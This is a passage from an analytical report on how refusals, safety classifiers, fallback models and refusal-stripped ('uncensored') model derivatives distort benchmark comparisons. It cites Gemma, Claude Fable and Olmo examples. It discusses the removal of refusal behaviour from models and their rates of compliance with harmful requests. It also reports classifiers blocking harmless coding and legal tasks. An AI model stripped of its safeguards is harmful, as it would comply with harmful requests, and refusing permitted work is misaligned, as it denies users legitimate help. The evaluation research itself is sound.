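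Selective publication is harder to correct for because makers also upload some of their failures. One of the 23 Gemma derivatives, advertised as uncensored, answered exactly as many harmful requests as the original. Seven uploads lacked some of their weights, which Abliterlitics filled in from Google's version. Two others were nearly identical, though neither listed the other as a source, and both had lost more than 20 points on GSM8K. Incomplete removal is also common among derivatives of larger models. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* compares 12 such derivatives and reports a highest compliance rate of 89.8 percent.

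The most popular derivative was also one of the most damaged. People had downloaded it 796,331 times, about 14 times as often as the next one. It had lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and 11.7 on MMLU-Pro, and it still failed to answer 28 percent of the harmful requests. Abliterlitics attributes its popularity to the story that an AI agent had built it and to the following of the person who promoted it. The second most downloaded derivative, the model trained on Claude's reasoning, had lost 17 points on GSM8K.

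Selecting stripped models by downloads can therefore make them look worse. Picking the most downloaded derivative would give a gap of −20.9 points on GSM8K, while picking the highest-scoring one would give +2.0. Neither figure is an estimate of what safety training did to Gemma, and the difference between them comes entirely from how the researcher chose the model.

### What a register of attempts would add

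Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance so that unwelcome results do not disappear. A similar register for stripped models would list every attempt, including those the maker discarded, along with its starting model, training data, template, precision, random seed and a set of tests chosen beforehand. Anyone could then calculate the average gap for each method and the distance, S, between that average and the published or popular examples. Outsiders can currently only guess S.

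Young's 2026 study reports all 42 edited models, regardless of how they scored. If Young had published only the best model, readers would have seen a gain of 0.9 points instead of an average loss of about half a point.

The repository surveys cannot replace such a register because they record only uploads, not all attempts, and some uploads later disappear. After 10a Labs had collected its data, the profile and models of an account with 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face. But a researcher could use the surveys to draw derivatives at random instead of taking the most popular ones, discard duplicates, and run each beside its original with the same template, precision and software. This would remove the selection that comes from users' preferences, but not the selection that comes from makers deciding which models to upload.

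## Benchmark items a model refused: how scoring turns refusals into missing capability

The last term in the gap equation, F, comes from how benchmarks score refusals. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for any other output, so a refusal and a mistake both earn zero. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, says that a refused item scores zero by default and that nobody can tell this zero from a genuine failure.

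### Two ways to score a refusal

Let q be the share of items that a model refuses and a its answered-only accuracy, the share of correct answers among the items it does answer. If refusals count as wrong, then

strict score = (1 − q) × a

Suppose a released model refuses 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. It gets 720 right, so its strict score, which counts refusals as wrong, is 72.0 percent. Someone then removes most of its refusals without changing anything it knows. The stripped model refuses only 20 questions and, at the same accuracy, gets 784 right, for a strict score of 78.4 percent. Its score has risen 6.4 points even though it has not recovered any lost skill.

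The size of this effect depends on how the model would have done on the items it refused. If b is the accuracy it would have had on those items, its accuracy on the whole benchmark would have been

R = (1 − q) × a + q × b

and the strict score falls short of this by q × b. In the example, refusals cost the released model 8.0 points and the stripped model 1.6. The difference of 6.4 points is F.

Scoring only the questions each model answered avoids the problem in this example, since both models get 80 percent. But this works only because the refused questions are exactly as hard as the others.

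### When refused items are harder or easier than the rest

Subtracting R from a gives the error in answered-only accuracy:

a − R = q × (a − b)

Answered-only accuracy overstates the model's ability if the refused items are harder than the rest, so that b is smaller than a, and understates it if they are easier. The next table uses the same invented benchmark and a released model that could answer 800 questions, but varies how many of the 100 refused questions it could have answered. The stripped model has the same knowledge and refuses nothing, so the true change in ability is zero in every row.

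| Refused questions the model could have answered | Released model, strict score | Released model, answered-only accuracy | Stripped model | Gap in strict scores | Gap in answered-only accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 of 100 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | +8.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | +5.0 | −3.3 |
| 95 of 100 | 70.5 | 78.3 | 80.0 | +9.5 | +1.7 |

When the refused questions are hard, answered-only accuracy makes the stripped model look damaged, because only it attempted them. Strict scoring, which counts refusals as wrong, gives the stripped model a higher score than the original.

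A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both models answered. In the second row, both would get 750 of those 900 right, so the gap would disappear. This shows whether the edit changed the model's performance on those questions, but not how capable either model is on the questions left out.

Without knowing b, a tester can still put limits on the released model's ability. At worst, it would have got every refused item wrong, and at best every one right, so

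strict score ≤ R ≤ strict score + q

The first row therefore gives a range from 72.0 to 82.0 percent. On a test with four options per question, a model that does no worse than guessing on the refused items would score at least a quarter of q above the strict score, which raises the lower limit to 74.5. The stripped model scored 80.0 and refused nothing, so using the wider range, the true change in ability lies between −2.0 and +8.0 points. Adding more questions of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range, because its width is the share of questions refused.

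### Scores from probabilities and scores from text

Whether a refusal can affect a score depends on the scoring method. One common method, used in the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the model can't refuse and F is zero. The other common method has the model write an answer, then searches the text for a letter, number or piece of working code. A refusal contains none of these, so it scores zero.

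A single set of results often mixes the two scoring methods. Abliterlitics' comparison of Gemma 4 12B derivatives uses probabilities to score the multiple-choice tests and written answers to score GSM8K. If the original model refused some items in both kinds of test, removing its refusals would raise only the scores that depend on written answers. It could then look as if safety training had harmed the model's mathematics but not its academic knowledge.

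Testers can score the same benchmark by different methods. Abliterlitics scores GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from probabilities. The GPQA results for Anthropic's Claude models come from written answers, where refusals changed the score by almost 38 points.

Scoring everything from probabilities would remove F, but models that normally reason before answering would have to choose an option without doing so. For Gemma 4 12B, Abliterlitics puts the gap between these scores and Google's published ones, which allow the model to reason first, at roughly 25 points. Scoring from probabilities is therefore a good way to compare what two versions of a model know, but it is a poor measure of how well either solves hard problems.

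### Claude Fable 5 with and without a substitute

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest example of how much the scoring of refusals can matter. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, separate programs called classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. A flagged prompt never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal unless they had chosen Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

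Vals AI, a company that tests models, used the fallback, and its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the model a score of 93.18 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The Batch reports that when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56 percent and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, because few of the index's tasks set off the classifiers.

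The 37.6-point difference between these two scores is the share of all the questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly as the substitute, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6 percent of them. They can't have blocked more than 44.4 percent, because Fable 5 got 55.6 percent right by itself. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore at least 89 percent, even though it ranked 94th under one of the scoring rules.

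None of this difference can come from safety training, because both scores describe the same model on the same questions, and the refusals came from classifiers outside it. Editing the weights to remove refusals would not have switched off those classifiers. The case shows only the effect of a scoring rule, but that effect is larger than any capability change in Young's experiments with refusal ablation.

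### Claude Fable 5.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for the next version, released in September 2026, with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. For two tests it reports how many tasks involved a fallback model, which is enough to calculate the other measures. On SRE Bench, for example, Fable 5.1 and its fallbacks solved 60 of 262 tasks. Counting the 195 tasks that involved a fallback as failures leaves 28 solved, all among the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone.

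| Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks attempted | 262 | 267 |
| Tasks involving a fallback | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Score with fallback | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Strict score | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Answered-only accuracy | 41.8% | 86.5% |
| Possible range of ability | 10.7–85.1% | 79.0–87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in a command-line environment, the classifiers intervened rarely enough that the measures are fairly close. On SRE Bench, the strict score is about a quarter of the answered-only accuracy, and the range of possible scores covers most of the scale, so Fable 5.1 may be very good or rather poor at these tasks.

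The score with fallback includes tasks that other models solved, so it does not measure Fable 5.1's ability directly, but it can suggest a lower bound. If Fable 5.1 would have solved at least as many of the blocked tasks as the fallback models did, it would have scored at least 22.9 percent on SRE Bench without the blocks. That is a reasonable assumption for a stronger model from the same company, though the assumption could be wrong for particular tasks.

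The classifiers also affected tasks far removed from biology and hacking. Counting fallbacks as failures lowered the score on Legal Research Bench from 55.3 to 54.3 percent and on a benchmark for legal agents from 6.7 to 5.8.

Anthropic released the successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a score of 65 on the firm's Intelligence Index and adds "Default Fallback" to the model's name. The label indicates that another model may have answered some questions, but not how many.

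### Identical weights, different scores

Anthropic sells the same weights under two names. Fable has strict classifiers, while Mythos has more permissive ones and is available only to vetted users. Any alignment tax from training is the same for both, so a difference between their scores can come only from the safeguards or from chance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1, a difference of about twice its standard error.

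paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, calls this the five points that safety costs. The description is fair if it means the results a customer receives, as opposed to what the model is able to do. Anthropic's explanation, which paddo quotes, is that an earlier and less precise set of cybersecurity safeguards intervened on some tasks. As paddo notes, the tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and the performance of graphics processors, and none of these is cybersecurity.

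A model's score can also change while its weights stay the same. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after Anthropic had withdrawn it, users complained that it had become less intelligent, though according to paddo its weights had not changed. Its score on Mercor's software engineering test fell about 10 points, to 54.8 percent. Mercor traced the drop to a new cybersecurity classifier that sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8.

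### Which tasks the classifiers stopped

The Fable models also provide evidence that refused items differ from the rest. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks in September 2026 and found that refusals depended heavily on the topic. The model almost never answered questions about viral escape or antibiotic resistance, but it always answered questions about zebrafish and mice and usually helped to write routine analysis code. On one benchmark it completed only 7 of 100 tasks and refused the other 93, so the score it was capable of could lie anywhere in a 93-point range. LatchBio concluded that it could hardly compare the model numerically with Opus 5, because the samples were small and the remaining tasks differed in difficulty.

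The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task. On another of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3 percent of the time in one harness and 16.8 percent in another. For Opus 5, the difference between the same two harnesses went the other way on most tests. Two testers could therefore report very different strict scores for the same model on the same tasks.

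Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came partway through a task, typically after the model had run four commands. Long tasks therefore have more chances to be stopped. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of setting off a classifier, a 10-step task would be stopped about 10 percent of the time and a 50-step task about 39 percent. Long tasks are often harder, so accuracy on answered tasks alone would come mainly from short, easy tasks and would overstate the model's ability.

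Results for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 hint at such a bias. Anthropic reports that 20.9 percent of its attempts hit a refusal, after which Opus 4.8 finished the task. Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on the test and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7. If the interrupted attempts had been a random sample and Opus 4.8 had done its usual work on them, the combined score should have been about

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9 percent

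Fable 5 actually scored 84.3. The interrupted tasks may have been harder than average, or taking over halfway may have been harder than starting from the beginning. The 2.6-point difference is also small enough to be partly noise.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, the refused tasks seem to have been about as hard as the rest. Judging by figures in The Batch, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0 percent of the full set. Using another model that rarely refuses is an easy way to check whether the refused items are harder, but it works less well when the two models have different strengths.

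### Refusals that come from the weights

Safety training can also cause refusals inside the model, and these are the refusals that stripping removes. To find out what these refusals hide, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues gave 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys (*How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, 2026 version). The models had to predict or imitate the views of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. An answer scored 1 if it matched the national average and lost points in proportion to its distance from that average.

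When a model refused, the researchers used the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at the first token of its reply to calculate which answer it favoured. On 29 sensitive questions, on subjects such as domestic violence and religious tolerance, these hidden answers scored an average of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers that models gave freely. The hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 alignment-trained models. The researchers call this the alignment veto and conclude that the training mostly blocks such knowledge without erasing it. In support of this, deleting the refusal direction made a model give the answer that its probabilities had already favoured.

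They tracked refusals by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through post-training. The last column below is the product of the other two measures, so each refusal counts as zero, as in the strict score.

| Stage of training | Sensitive questions refused | Score on questions answered | Score with refusals as zero |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 | 0.543 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 | 0.545 |
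| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 | 0.429 |

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the quality of the answers hardly changed, but the score that counts refusals as zero fell by about a fifth. Someone who saw only the last column would think that this stage had made the model much worse at predicting opinion in these countries. The stage is a poor match for "safety training", because for Olmo 3 Instruct it used chat, mathematics and code, so the extra refusals need not come from safety data.

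Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" to mean how much more often a model refuses sensitive questions than harmless ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points. Other researchers use the same term for lost capability, which is a different measurement.

The evidence that hidden answers are *better* is weaker than the evidence that they exist. The models refused some questions and answered others, so the two averages partly compare different questions. The measure may also favour the hidden answers, because a weighted average of several options tends to fall closer to a national average than any single option does. The researchers reply that such an artefact should appear on all questions, but they found no significant difference on less sensitive ones. They also found that the full spread of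 hidden answers was closer to the spread of human opinion. But when they extended the test to 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average scores disappeared. It is safer to conclude that the hidden answers were about as good as the open ones, so it is still a mistake to count them as ignorance.

When a stripped model scores higher on questions the released model refused, the entire gain can therefore come from answers the released model already had. The experiment provides little evidence about mathematics or programming, where a model has to work through a problem and its first token seldom contains the answer.

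### Stripped models that never finish

Stripped models can lose points in a similar way without refusing anything. Some reason in circles until they reach the tester's length limit without giving an answer, which counts as wrong. Abliterlitics measured this on GSM8K for the official Gemma 4 12B and 12 derivatives. Nobody has reviewed the comparison, but the published counts match the percentages.

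| Model | Score on all 1,319 problems | Unfinished | Accuracy on finished answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Official Gemma 4 12B | 82.0 | 7.6 | 88.7 |
| Highest-scoring derivative | 83.4 | 6.9 | 89.6 |
| huihui-ai's derivative | 66.9 | 24.0 | 88.0 |
| Lowest-scoring derivative | 53.1 | 38.2 | 86.0 |

The same formula applies, with unfinished answers in place of refusals. Huihui-ai's derivative appears to have lost 15 points of mathematical ability when all the problems are counted, but it lost less than one point on the problems it finished. For the lowest-scoring derivative, the loss is 29 points on all the problems and under three on those it finished.

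Abliterlitics probably goes too far in treating accuracy on finished answers as the true ceiling of each model's ability and attributing the rest to unstable reasoning. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so the unfinished ones are likely to be harder than average, and leaving them out would inflate the scores of the models with the most unfinished problems. The lowest-scoring derivative failed to finish 504 problems, and if it had finished them all, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 53.1 to 91.3 percent. Scoring the official model on the same 504 would show whether they are unusually hard.

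Unlike a model that refuses a problem, one that cannot stop reasoning has a real fault, even if its mathematical knowledge is intact. If the edit caused the fault, the lost points count toward D, the damage from the edit. But they are a poor measure of lost mathematical knowledge, and letting the model reason for longer might recover some of them.

Refusals and unfinished answers both score zero. Refusals by the released model make the stripped model look better by comparison, while unfinished answers by the stripped model make the stripped model look worse. If both happen on the same benchmark, they can cancel and leave the two models with nearly equal scores, hiding both effects.

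### What to report

A comparison between a released and a stripped model should report, for each model on each test, the share of items it refused, its strict score, its answered-only accuracy, and whether another model answered any items in its place. The number of unfinished answers should go in a separate column. If another model did answer, the comparison should give its name and the number of items it answered. UK AISI's software records both, although Anthropic's interface does not report why a classifier declined a request that a fallback then answered.

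Testers should also report whether refusals came from the model or from a classifier in front of it, since only the model's own refusals could have been trained into its weights. For long tasks, they should report how they count a refusal that comes partway through and which harness they used.

Publishing the result for every item would be better still, because anyone could then compare the two models on the questions both answered. But even one extra number helps a great deal. With Vals AI's count of 195 tasks, readers can calculate Fable 5.1's answered-only accuracy on SRE Bench. The Batch gives no such count for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, so its accuracy on the questions it answered could be anything from 89 to 100 percent.
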